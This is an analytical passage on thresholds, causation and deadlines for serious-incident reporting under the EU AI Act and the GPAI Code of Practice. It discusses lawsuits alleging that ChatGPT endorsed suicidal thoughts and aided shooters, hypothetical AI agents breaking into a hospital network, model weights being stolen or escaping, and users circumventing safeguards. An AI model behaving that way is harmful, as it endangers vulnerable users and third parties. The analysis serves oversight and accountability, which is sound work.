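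The Commission gives three examples of breaches on a large scale: a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods or with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. None of the examples includes a number, but in each one the same fault will continue to affect more people.

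Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission uses examples with one victim. In one, from the part on indirect harm, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags "a person" as unreliable and a lender then refuses the loan. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks and investors, pointed out this inconsistency and asked for objective criteria. It also found it unclear whether the large-scale condition applies to deployers. The Commission had evidently not settled where to draw the line, because its questionnaire asked respondents for examples on both sides.

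A numerical threshold for serious harm would be hard to choose. Suppose one recruitment tool screens a million applicants and wrongly rejects 5,000 (0.5 percent) because of their gender. Another screens 60 applicants and rejects all 30 women for the same reason. A threshold of 1,000 people would cover only the first tool, while a threshold of 10 percent of applicants would cover only the second. The Commission's recruitment example seems to cover both.

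The Act implies that a breach of rights in one country can be "large scale", perhaps even a breach at a single large employer. It defines a *widespread infringement* partly as one that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. The Commission treats this as an additional condition that some serious incidents meet, and those incidents have a shorter reporting deadline. If "large scale" already required victims in several countries, nearly every reportable breach of rights would be a widespread infringement, and the longer deadline for other breaches would rarely apply.

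For general-purpose models, it is also unclear whether to count the people affected at one company or across all companies using the model. AFME described a case in which an update to a third-party model introduces a new bias, and a recruitment system built on the model starts to exclude candidates from a particular group. Suppose 200 companies use such systems and each wrongly rejects 15 people. Each company sees only 15 of the 3,000 wrongful rejections. The model provider should count all 3,000, because Article 55 concerns incidents of its model and the rejections have a single cause. The provider may never learn the total unless the companies tell it.

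The "large scale" condition appears only in the draft on high-risk systems, so a model provider may not be able to rely on it to leave out smaller breaches. The July 2025 guidelines refer to the harm in point (c) without that condition. Until the AI Office adopts it for models, it is safer to report any breach that significantly affects a fundamental right and has a cause likely to recur.

### Harm to property

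The draft gives a number only for property damage. The European Commission considers this damage serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose. The cost of repair and the loss of value are not decisive, but they "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price".

For a machine that cost €40,000, the floor is €2,000. If an AI system damages the machine and the repair costs €1,500, the damage is not serious. A €2,500 repair is above the floor, but the damage may still not count if the machine keeps working, because the owner's loss alone is not enough.

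Because the floor is a percentage, it gives strange results for very cheap and very expensive property:

| Property | Purchase price | Floor (5%) | Damage | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that still works | €40,000 | €2,000 | €1,500 | Not serious, below the floor |
| Machine that still works | €40,000 | €2,000 | €2,500 | Above the floor, but probably not serious |
| Toaster, destroyed | €30 | €1.50 | €30 | Serious on a literal reading |
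| Refinery, out of operation | €2 billion | €100 million | €80 million | Not serious, below the floor |

A provider would be expected to report the refinery but not the toaster. The Commission's footnote about scale and monetary value would help to exclude the toaster. The refinery is harder to include, because the words "in any case" make the floor a minimum requirement. A provider could bring the refinery within the definition by treating the destroyed distillation unit, rather than the whole plant, as the damaged property, but the draft does not say which of the two to use.

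The purchase price is an awkward basis in other ways. A house bought for €60,000 in 1985 has a floor of €3,000, even if it is now worth ten times as much. A family heirloom or a medieval manuscript may have no purchase price at all. The Commission lists the cultural or historical significance of property among the factors to consider, along with people's livelihoods and quality of life, the permanence of the damage and its effects on surrounding areas. It doesn't say whether any of these factors can make damage below the floor count as serious.

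It is also unclear how long the owner must be without the property for the damage to count as serious. If a technician can repair the machine in two days, the owner loses the use of it only briefly. The factor of permanence then suggests that the damage is not serious, but the cost of repair may suggest that it is.

The largest gap for general-purpose models concerns data and money. An AI agent with access to a company's computers is more likely to delete a database or make a bad payment than to break a machine. The draft refers to repair, replacement and purchase price, which suits physical goods. A database that a company built itself has no purchase price, although deleting it can make it unusable. A payment of €500,000 to a fraudster leaves no damaged object. The Commission could reasonably treat the database as property and measure the damage by the cost of rebuilding it. Pure financial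 loss, however large, is harder to fit into the wording of point (d).

### Harm to the environment

For environmental harm, the European Commission relies on two other EU laws. It cites the environmental liability directive for the relevant types of damage, which are harm to protected species and habitats, water and land. It takes a much stricter standard from the environmental crime directive: irreversible or long-lasting widespread damage to significant ecosystems, to habitats in protected areas, or to the quality of air, soil or water.

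The second directive also lists factors for judging how serious the damage is: the condition of the environment beforehand, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed. The Commission adds two examples of its own, contamination of environmental resources and disruption of natural ecosystems, before the placeholder.

These sources can lead to different answers. Suppose an AI system at a water treatment plant opens the wrong valve and releases chlorine into a stream. Fish die along two kilometres of it, and the stream recovers within a season. This is contamination, so it matches the Commission's example. It is also damage to water, one of the types in the liability directive. It would probably not meet the crime directive's standard, because the damage was neither irreversible nor long-lasting and affected a small area.

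The criminal-law standard is a questionable choice for a reporting duty. Legislators set a high bar for crimes because a conviction can send someone to prison. A report has much milder consequences and is meant to let the authority find out what happened. The four factors are more useful because a provider can assess each of them, at least roughly, soon after an event. But the Commission gives no minimum area, duration or concentration, so two careful companies could consider the same factors and disagree.

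### Cybersecurity breaches

The Commission's separate category for models has the fewest criteria. It covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, but the Code has no test for how serious these must be. The draft guidance can't be applied by analogy, because high-risk systems have no such category.

The other harms are a poor model for a stolen-weights test because they depend on damage that has already occurred, while most of the harm from stolen weights comes later. Under NIS 2's more suitable rule, an incident is significant if it has caused or "is capable of causing" severe operational disruption. That test could similarly be based on what the thief can now do.

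Thefts of model weights and unauthorised access to them vary in seriousness. A contractor might open the storage that holds the weights of a two-year-old model anyone can already download, or a criminal group might copy the complete weights of an unreleased model that is good at finding security flaws. Only the criminal group gains a dangerous ability. The model's capabilities, the share of the weights copied and the intruder's identity would all be relevant, and the provider can usually say something about each within days.

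For attacks that a model carries out on others, severity could depend on the access it gained. A model that scans another company's network and finds nothing has done far less harm than one that takes over the administrator's account. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a model that reads some internal files but changes nothing. Without a published test, a signatory has to decide for itself which of these cases are serious. It should probably report when in doubt, because access to a few files is often the start of a larger breach.

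### How high the threshold should be

Companies used the consultation to object to vague thresholds and to argue for high ones. BSA (2025), the business software industry's trade association, wanted reporting to concentrate on serious harms. It argued that if companies had to report every time a model "hiccups", the system would become "noisy, costly, and less capable of spotting the serious incidents". In a summary of its formal submission, BSA also asked for proportionality in what qualifies as a serious incident.

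Software companies have a good argument for fewer reports, though they also have an interest in making it because they would bear the cost of reporting. The Commission uses a version of the argument in the draft. If an authority received 3,000 reports a year, it would get about twelve every working day and have seven days to act on each. A small team would spend most of its time closing trivial cases, and a report about a fatal fault could wait in the same queue as one about a wrong address.

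Banks asked for clarity more than for a higher threshold. AFME accepted the Commission's examples of serious and irreversible disruptions without asking for more. For fundamental rights, it wanted a criterion as objective as the 5 percent floor for property damage. Such a criterion would make compliance easier, but the toaster and refinery examples show that a precise threshold can still give the wrong result.

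The Commission also invited academics and civil society to respond. *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) is an expanded version of the response by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, published because the online form had imposed "an extremely short character limit". Respondents who disagreed with the Commission's examples of serious harm had 500 characters to explain why. That limit leaves very little room to argue where to set a threshold, and it favours organisations with a simple request. The Commission promised to publish an aggregated summary of the responses, without quoting respondents directly.

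The first argument for a low threshold is that it gives authorities early warning. In the example of the biased model update, 200 companies each reject 15 people, and none of them would think its own breach was large-scale. If they all wait until the numbers are large, the authority learns of the problem only after thousands of people have lost a chance at a job. An authority can set minor reports aside, but it cannot act on incidents that companies never report. A high threshold also leaves borderline decisions to the company with the most to lose from reporting.

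Which side is right depends partly on who has to report. Many companies may one day provide high-risk systems, so a fairly high threshold makes sense for them. Far fewer companies provide models with systemic risk, and they all report to one central body, the AI Office. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, they may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. One report could then cover the 3,000 rejected applicants. This reduces the risk of flooding the AI Office, while a missed pattern in a model can spread to every product built on it. For models, a low threshold with grouped reports therefore seems better.

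A threshold could also depend on whether a fault will recur, rather than on the number of people affected. All three of the Commission's examples of rights infringements involve a fault that will recur until someone corrects it. A provider can often recognise such a fault after a handful of cases, long before it knows how many people are affected. Most faults in general-purpose models recur, however, so the threshold would also have to require a significant effect on each person.

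### Criteria that remain open

| Term | What the text says | What is missing | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to health | The draft includes any temporary impairment of a body function | A minimum duration, and a rule for minor harm to very many people | A duration in days, and a separate test for mass harm |
| Serious psychological disease | The draft requires impairment of significant life activities | Whether a diagnosis is necessary, and whether a worsened illness counts | Signs that a provider can recognise from conversations and complaints |
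| Serious disruption | The draft includes any "disruption in social and economic activities" | A lower limit | A minimum number of people affected and hours without service |
| Irreversible disruption | The Act requires it, and the draft lists five signs | A consistent repair time, and a quantity for contamination | One repair time for all types of infrastructure, for example six months |
| Infringement of fundamental rights | The Act has no threshold, and the draft adds significant interference "on a large scale" | The meaning of "large scale", and whether to count victims by product or by model | A test based on recurring faults, with victims counted across all products that use the model |
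| Serious harm to property | The draft requires loss of intended use and damage above 5% of the purchase price | An absolute amount, a rule for property without a purchase price, and the treatment of data | Minimum and maximum amounts in euros, and replacement cost as an alternative to purchase price |
| Serious harm to the environment | The draft borrows from two directives and ends its examples with "[…]" | Quantities, and a choice between the two standards | Minimum areas and recovery times for water, soil and habitats |
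| Serious cybersecurity breach | The Code names cyberattacks and the theft or escape of weights | Any test of seriousness | A test of what the intruder can now do, or of the access that the model gained |

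## Whether the model caused the harm

A serious harm falls under Article 3(49) only if the AI led to it, "directly or indirectly". When a patient dies in a hospital, the illness, a doctor's mistake and a wrong ranking by the triage assistant may all have contributed. The Commission's draft guidance explains what it means for a high-risk system to cause a harm. The Code specifies how sure the provider of a GPAI model must be before reporting.

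### The but-for test

The European Commission uses a but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened "in its concrete form" without it. Suppose the triage assistant ranks a man with a heart attack as low priority, and he dies after four hours in the waiting room. If a correct ranking would have led to treatment that saved him, the error caused his death. His heart disease was a cause too, but the test doesn't require the error to be the only one.

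The words "in its concrete form" make the test broader than it first appears. If the man would have died in surgery that evening anyway, the error still changed when and where he died, so on a literal reading the error was a cause of his death. The Commission probably only wanted to stop providers from arguing that a victim would have died sooner or later.

Indirect causation covers what the Commission calls secondary effects, such as harm to a patient whose doctor relied on a wrong analysis of a scan. In another example, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer looks only at the applications that passed. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting just because a person made the final decision. None of the Commission's examples covers a doctor who saw a warning that the output was unreliable and ignored it.

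But-for tests have a well-known weakness when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a hospital uses two models from different companies and sends a patient home if either rates him as low risk. Both wrongly rate him as low risk, and he dies. The hospital would still have sent him home if only one model had made the error, so neither error passes the test. The draft has no special rule for such cases.

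### How sure the provider must be

Under the draft, it is also enough that the malfunction probably caused the harm. Without the malfunction, the harm must have been "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". The word "respectively" is unclear here, but it may be a literal translation of the German *beziehungsweise*, which can mean "or rather". If that is the intended meaning, the Commission treats a reasonable likelihood as a probability above 50 percent.

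The Code sets a lower threshold for reporting, since signatories only need to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the harm. Suppose a cardiologist estimates that the man in the waiting room had a 30 percent chance of surviving with prompt treatment. He would probably have died anyway, so the error would not meet a test that requires a more than 50 percent chance that it caused his death. The chatbot company could still reasonably suspect that its model contributed. Thirty percent is probably enough to require a report, although the Code gives no figure.

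A low trigger makes sense for early warning, because a company can rarely prove a cause before investigating. Samwald and colleagues also try to make reporting less risky for companies. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Act's confidentiality rules apply to the information they send. A company being sued by a victim's family will still hesitate to write that it suspects its own model caused the harm.

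### Deliberate misuse

The European Commission's draft treats a system as causing an incident only if people used it for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. This is sensible for the triage assistant, because the software firm could hardly have prepared for a prison using it to decide which inmates were faking illness.

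The limit suits general-purpose models badly because they have no single intended purpose and some of the worst harms that regulators expect from them involve deliberate misuse. Two of the four systemic risks that every signatory must assess are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and large-scale cyberattacks. Samwald and colleagues say that part of the danger in both cases is that models could make such attacks easier for "malicious actors". A reporting rule that excluded deliberate misuse would not cover a terrorist attack planned with the model's help.

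The Code contains no such exclusion, and several of its provisions imply that misuse can cause a reportable incident. Measure 3.5 suggests that companies collect information about breaches of their usage rules and the incidents that follow. Measure 9.2 requires companies to include in their root cause analysis any "circumventions" of the model's safeguards, for example by a user whose prompts got around them.

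Even if the AI Office applied the draft's limit to models, it would exclude little, because signatories must write scenarios of how each systemic risk could materialise. For example, a company that has described how a criminal might use its model to attack a power grid can't later call such an attack unforeseeable.

Foreseeability also matters differently in reporting than in a lawsuit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the attacker's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone. In a complaint filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General likewise alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters. OpenAI's defence concerns what it knew before the attack, whereas a reporting duty applies afterwards, when a company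 can search for the attacker's conversations, and does not depend on whether the company could have prevented the attack.

### Why providers often cannot see the harm

If the triage assistant contributes to a death, the draft expects the hospital to tell the software firm within 24 hours. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the chatbot company that provides the model. Because national authorities notify the Commission of serious incidents, the AI Office could hear of the death before the chatbot company does. The company's only record may be a list of symptoms and a ranking, among millions of other requests, with no sign of what happened to the patient.

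The cause may also lie in another company's model. Suppose the hospital uses speech recognition to transcribe what patients tell the nurse, and it turns "chest pain" into "no chest pain". The language model then ranks the patient reasonably, given the transcript. Nothing in its logs looks wrong, so someone would have to compare the recording with the transcript to find the error.

If a company has published its model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, and the company receives no logs. When a company runs the model itself, data protection law and contracts with business customers can still limit how long it keeps conversations and who may read them.

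*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) recommends considering reports from many groups. It cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, where most reports came from one central system but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent. The equivalent for AI would be to collect reports from hospitals, software firms, users and relatives as well as model providers.

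### Where signatories have to look

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review sources beyond their own records, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, has an entry on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI.

They also have to consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, including:

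- feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms;
- regular conversations with people whom the model may affect;
- searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model;
- analysis of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy.

A signatory that offers its own product must monitor the model inside that product. The chatbot company therefore has to monitor its chatbot, but it relies largely on the software firm and others for information about the triage assistant.

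Signatories must make it easier for other companies, users and third parties to report incidents to the signatory or the authorities, by telling these groups about direct reporting channels, "if available". The words "if available" weaken the duty, because a company without a channel could argue that the Code does not require it to create one.

A reporting channel is also useless if nobody reads the messages. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, who is suing OpenAI over psychological harm, alleges that the company did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025. In another case, a woman sued because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it suspended his account when it was first told about the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

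### A death by suicide after months of conversations

Suppose a 20-year-old student in Lyon talks to the chatbot most evenings for five months. He first asks about coursework, then writes that he feels hopeless, and eventually says he wants to die. He then dies by suicide. A death is always serious enough to report, so whether the company must report this one depends on the link between the death and its model.

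The company can establish that the model was involved once it connects the student to an account and reads the conversations. But it may not know that he is dead, because his account just becomes inactive, as accounts also do when people lose interest.

The fact that someone used a chatbot before dying by suicide isn't enough to justify a suspicion that the chatbot caused the death. OpenAI stated in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If they died by suicide at roughly the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 81,000 deaths among them each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

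The company therefore needs evidence from what the model wrote. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a group of lawsuits whose main allegations are that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. If the student's last conversations contained such replies, the company would have good reason to suspect a link. The suspicion would be much weaker if he had mentioned his mood once and the model had encouraged him to call a helpline.

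Real cases are rarely so clear. Adam Raine died in April 2025, before the EU reporting duty began, but the dispute about his death shows what a provider would have to weigh. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cites his statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

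OpenAI also claims that the teenager got around its safety features. His family's lawyer replies that he used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*).

None of OpenAI's arguments would rule out causation under a but-for test. Someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts might have lived if a particular conversation had not happened. Referrals to help may have come alongside replies that made things worse. Teenagers often try to get around restrictions, so this is foreseeable misuse even under the draft's limit. The arguments make a causal link less certain, but a signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion of one.

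Whether the chatbot caused the death also depends on what its behaviour is compared with. The teenager's earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that he might have died even if he had never used a chatbot. But he might have had a better chance of surviving with one that responded well every time. The draft's phrase "without it" refers to the incident or malfunction, which favours the comparison with a chatbot that worked properly.

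OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged 377 messages in Raine's conversations as self-harm content (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Such flags can alert a company that a user is in danger, but not that he has died. After a death, they would help the company find the relevant conversations quickly.

A company can take months to learn of a death. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Lebanese investigators examined his devices but left the family without information for three months. The family sued OpenAI in October. If OpenAI first learned of his death from the lawsuit,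 it learned almost six months after he died.

Outsiders can't yet judge these competing accounts. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raine complaint quoted selected chats without enough context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2026, a San Francisco judge was coordinating 33 lawsuits, but he had not approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

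Nine US states are also suing OpenAI. The eight that sued in October mainly accuse it of making false claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A court could rule on that accusation without determining what caused any particular death.

A signatory can't wait for such rulings. In the student's case, the company should report once it knows of his death and has found replies that encouraged him. It can include the evidence against a link in the same report.

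### Contribution, statistics and disagreement

Neither the draft nor the Code specifies how large a model's contribution has to be. Suppose a fraudster uses the chatbot to correct the spelling in one of 200 emails. The fraud would have succeeded without the correction. A harder case is one where a model gives an attacker instructions that he could also have found in a library after a week's search. For the most severe risks, Samwald and colleagues refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", which could also serve as a test of contribution. Commitment 9 ties the resources for handling an incident to the model's "degree of involvement", but it doesn't set a minimum degree for reporting.

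Some harms are visible only in statistics. If a chatbot raised the suicide rate among 900 million users by 1 percent, it would cause about 810 additional deaths a year, bringing the total to roughly 81,810. Nobody could tell which deaths were the additional ones, and the average chance that the chatbot had caused any one of the deaths would be only 1 percent. A company that examined each death separately might never have grounds for a report, even if a good study showed the overall increase.

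The Code could be read as allowing companies to report the increase itself. Signatories have to review research papers for information about serious incidents, and a report can describe an "affected group" instead of a single victim. But Article 3(49) refers to "the death of a person", so a company could argue that the definition requires an identifiable death. Some harm may also not show up in statistics. If a chatbot talked some users out of suicide and encouraged others to attempt it, the overall suicide rate might not change.

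The Code and the draft also don't specify who settles a dispute between companies, or how. Suppose the software firm blames the language model for a wrong ranking, while the chatbot company blames the firm's instructions to the model. Both may be right, since either a better model or better instructions could have prevented the error. Each company has to judge its own duty to report, and a credible complaint from the software firm may be enough to give the chatbot company a reasonable suspicion. If the chatbot company still refuses to report, the AI Office can demand its documents and test the model.

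## When the report is due

A company that has signed the Code has between two and fifteen days to send its first report on a serious incident. Measure 9.3 sets the deadline by the type of harm, much as Article 73 does for high-risk systems. Article 55, the provision that legally binds model providers, does not specify a number of days.

| Type of harm | Code (GPAI models with systemic risk) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Article 55 alone |
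|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | Without undue delay |
| Widespread infringement | No separate deadline | 2 days | Without undue delay |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No such category | Without undue delay |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | Without undue delay |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days | Without undue delay |

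The deadlines differ most for a widespread infringement, which affects people in several member states. Suppose a recruitment tool built on the chatbot company's model rejects women in France, Spain and Poland at the same time because the model is biased. Article 73 would give the tool's provider two days to report, while the Code would give the chatbot company fifteen. It seems the chatbot company should have the shorter deadline, because other products built on its model may have the same fault.

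All these deadlines are outer limits. Article 73 requires a report "immediately" once the provider has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and Commitment 9 repeats the Act's "without undue delay". A company that has the facts on the second day therefore can't simply wait until the fifteenth. The days in Measure 9.3 are presumably calendar days, since the Code refers to "business days" elsewhere.

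The Article 73 deadlines matter less for now, because hardly any provider falls under that article before December 2027.

### Companies that have not signed the Code

For a company that has not signed the Code, the only deadline is "without undue delay". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the same phrase for breaches of personal data but adds a limit of 72 hours "where feasible". The AI Act sets no such limit for models, so a non-signatory that reports a theft of weights on the eighth day has not automatically broken the law, but it would have to explain the delay. The AI Office might accept that engineers needed the time to confirm the theft, but would be less patient if the report had spent a week waiting for legal review.

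The phrase can also be stricter than the Code. A provider that knows someone is using its model to attack a power grid would struggle to justify waiting 48 hours to report it. Signatories have the same statutory duty and could face the same argument, though they can reply that the Commission has accepted the Code as adequate.

Missing a deadline in the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act. A signatory that reports a death on the twelfth day has broken its commitment and weakened its evidence of compliance, but the AI Office would still have to show that the delay was undue. A long failure to report could become expensive, because the Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues.

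### What starts the count

Under the Code, the deadline is counted from when the signatory becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident", regardless of when the incident happened. If a company discovers today that a thief copied its model's weights a year ago, the report is due in five days.

The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved, even if it already knew about the harm. Suppose the chatbot company reads in a newspaper on 1 March that a patient died after a triage error. On 12 March, the software firm tells the company that the triage assistant runs on the company's model. The ten days run from 12 March, so the report is due by 22 March.

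This rule is fair to model providers, which often can't connect a harm to their model until someone else tells them. But it also favours companies that don't look for incidents, because the Code has no rule that treats a company as aware of what it should have known. Measure 9.1 partly fills this gap, because a signatory that never checked media reports or incident databases would break that measure even if no reporting deadline had started.

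Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must report if it establishes or reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, but the ten days run from when it learned that the model was involved. In the case of the student in Lyon, the company might match him to an account on 1 June but not read the replies that encouraged him until 20 June. If the match alone counts as knowing that the model was involved, the report was due on 11 June, nine days before the company had good reason to suspect its model. The sensible reading is that the company must look into a known death promptly and, if it first suspects its model after the ten days, report at once.

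Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately after it finds a likely causal link, and in any event within fifteen days of becoming aware of the serious incident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) merges these two limits and starts the deadlines only when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and sees a reasonable likelihood of a link. The wording partly supports this reading, since an event is a "serious incident" only if the AI led to the harm. But a slow investigation would then postpone the deadline, and the words "in any event" would have little effect.

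### Whose awareness counts

Neither the Code nor the Act specifies whose knowledge within a company starts the reporting period. A provider may first hear of an incident through a support agent who reads an angry email, or a contractor who reviews flagged conversations. If the period starts when the support agent reads the email, two days of it may pass before anyone qualified sees the message. If it starts only when the legal department knows, a company could gain time by passing messages on slowly.

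Other EU rules count the deadline from different points. Guidance on medical devices counts from the day the first employee or representative of the manufacturer receives the information. For personal data, the European data protection authorities count from when a company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and allow a short investigation first. The medical device rule is the safer one for a signatory to use, particularly for the two-day deadline.

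A company also needs a way to get information about an incident to the people who can report it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes OpenAI's incident response plans, which include escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. The same document lists "no information found" for Google DeepMind's reporting framework. If a company sets its escalation threshold too high, an incident may not reach the people who can report it in time, and the company can miss the deadline even when everyone follows the procedure.

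Article 73 refers to the awareness of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", which makes it unclear whose awareness starts the count. If the deployer's did, a software firm would lose a day when a hospital noticed an error on Monday and told the firm on Tuesday. The phrase more likely refers to a deployer that has taken over the provider's duties because it can't reach the provider. The European Commission assumes a provider can't be reached if it hasn't answered within 24 hours. In its draft guidance, the Commission generally counts from the provider's awareness, but the paragraph on infrastructure refers to the "provider/deployer" without explanation.

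### Exceptional circumstances

The deadlines in Measure 9.3 apply "save in exceptional circumstances". The Code doesn't explain what these are, who decides or how much extra time a company gets. An attack that shuts down the company's own communications would probably qualify, but a staff shortage over Christmas should not. A police request to keep an investigation quiet is a weaker reason for delay than such an attack, because the Act's confidentiality rules already cover reports to the AI Office.

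Under the GDPR, a company that notifies an authority late must give reasons for the delay. The Code has no such requirement, but a careful signatory would send the AI Office a short message before the deadline to explain why the report will be late. The requirement to report "without undue delay" still applies, so the exception can't justify delaying the report indefinitely.

### Updates and the final report

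The initial report doesn't have to include a root cause analysis. The signatory then sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a complete final report within 60 days of its resolution. Article 73 has no comparable stages. It allows an incomplete first report "followed by a complete report" but sets no deadline for the complete report.

Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Because repair is required only "if possible", a signatory can close a case in which someone has died. The signatory initially judges whether it has done enough. If it never considers an incident resolved, it could send updates for years without completing the root cause analysis, since intermediate reports need to include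 further information only "as available".

The rule on grouping similar incidents is also ambiguous. Signatories may add later incidents to the report on the first if they occur "within the reporting timelines", which could mean the period before the initial report or the whole period until the final one. Suppose the company learns on 1 June that its chatbot's medical advice put a user in hospital. The initial report is due by 16 June and the first update by 14 July. On 20 June the company learns that the same advice has killed another user. A separate report on the death would be due by 30 June, but under the wider reading the company could wait and report it in the 14 July update. The narrower reading is better because grouping should reduce paperwork without delaying the report of a death.

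### A worked timeline

On Saturday 20 February 2027, a criminal uses an agent built on the chatbot company's model to break into a hospital's network, where the agent copies and locks patient files. The hospital restores the files from a backup within a day, so there is no sign of irreversible disruption. On 3 March, the hospital's security consultants send the company logs showing that the agent ran on its model. The company treats the event as a serious cybersecurity breach.

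| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | The breach occurs | Does not start the count |
| 3 March | The company learns of its model's involvement | Starts the count |
| 8 March | Initial report due | 5 days after 3 March |
| 5 April | First intermediate report due | 4 weeks after 8 March |
| 3 May | Second intermediate report due | 4 weeks after 5 April |
| 10 May | The company resolves the incident | Ends the four-week updates |
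| 9 July | Final report due | 60 days after 10 May |

If the company uses all the time it has, the AI Office first hears of the attack 16 days after it happened. Eleven of those days passed before the company knew of its model's role. The full root cause analysis may arrive as late as 9 July, 139 days after the attack. After the update on 3 May, the company doesn't have to send anything for 67 days, even though it has just finished its corrective measures and probably has the most to report.

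Reporting early also makes the updates due earlier. If the company sends its initial report on 5 March, the updates are due by 2 April and 30 April. If it resolves the incident before the first update is due, it can go straight to the final report.

### When a death comes to light

Now suppose that a patient at the hospital died on 21 February because doctors could not see her allergy records. If the company already knows this on 3 March, a report on the death is due by 13 March, but the report on the breach is still due by 8 March. The company can cover both in one report if it submits it by 8 March.

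The text is less clear if the company hears of the death on 15 March, after its initial report. Measure 9.3 counts the ten days from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement "in the incident". If the incident is the break-in, the company has known of that involvement since 3 March, and the deadline for reporting the death passed on 13 March, before the company heard of it. The drafters can't have meant this, and it makes more sense to count from 15 March, when the company could first connect its model to the death. The report would then be due by 25 March, eleven days before the next scheduled update on 5 April. The Code doesn't expressly require a new report when another harm emerges from a known incident, but waiting for that update would be hard to reconcile with the shorter deadline for deaths.

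A death matters more if the breach was not reportable by itself. If the agent had only read a few files, the company might reasonably have decided that the breach was not serious and sent nothing on 8 March. Its duty to report would then begin when it learned of the death on 15 March, and the report would be due by 25 March.

Other discoveries can bring the deadline forward. If the company learns on 5 March that the backup was faulty and the hospital has permanently lost years of patient records, the event may be an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company would then have two days to report it, until 7 March, a day before the breach deadline. If the two days were counted from 3 March instead, the report would be due on 5 March, the day the company learned of the loss.

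### The medical device model

The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 so closely that legislators almost certainly copied them. Under Article 87, a manufacturer has two days to report a serious public health threat, ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and fifteen for other serious incidents. Much of the wording is similar too, including the duty to report immediately after establishing a causal link and the option of an incomplete first report. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had only a fifteen-day deadline, and the shorter ones came later in the negotiations.

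The deadlines for medical devices reasonably depend more on urgency than on the severity of the harm. A public health threat, such as a contaminated batch of implants, can still hurt many people, so an authority needs to know about it quickly. A device that caused a single death may not put anyone else in immediate danger, so that report can come later.

The AI Act keeps the deadlines from the medical device rules but applies them to different events, which weakens the reasoning behind them. Its two-day deadline covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is irreversible, and by then much of the damage has often been done. The same deadline fits widespread infringements better, because they are often still going on.

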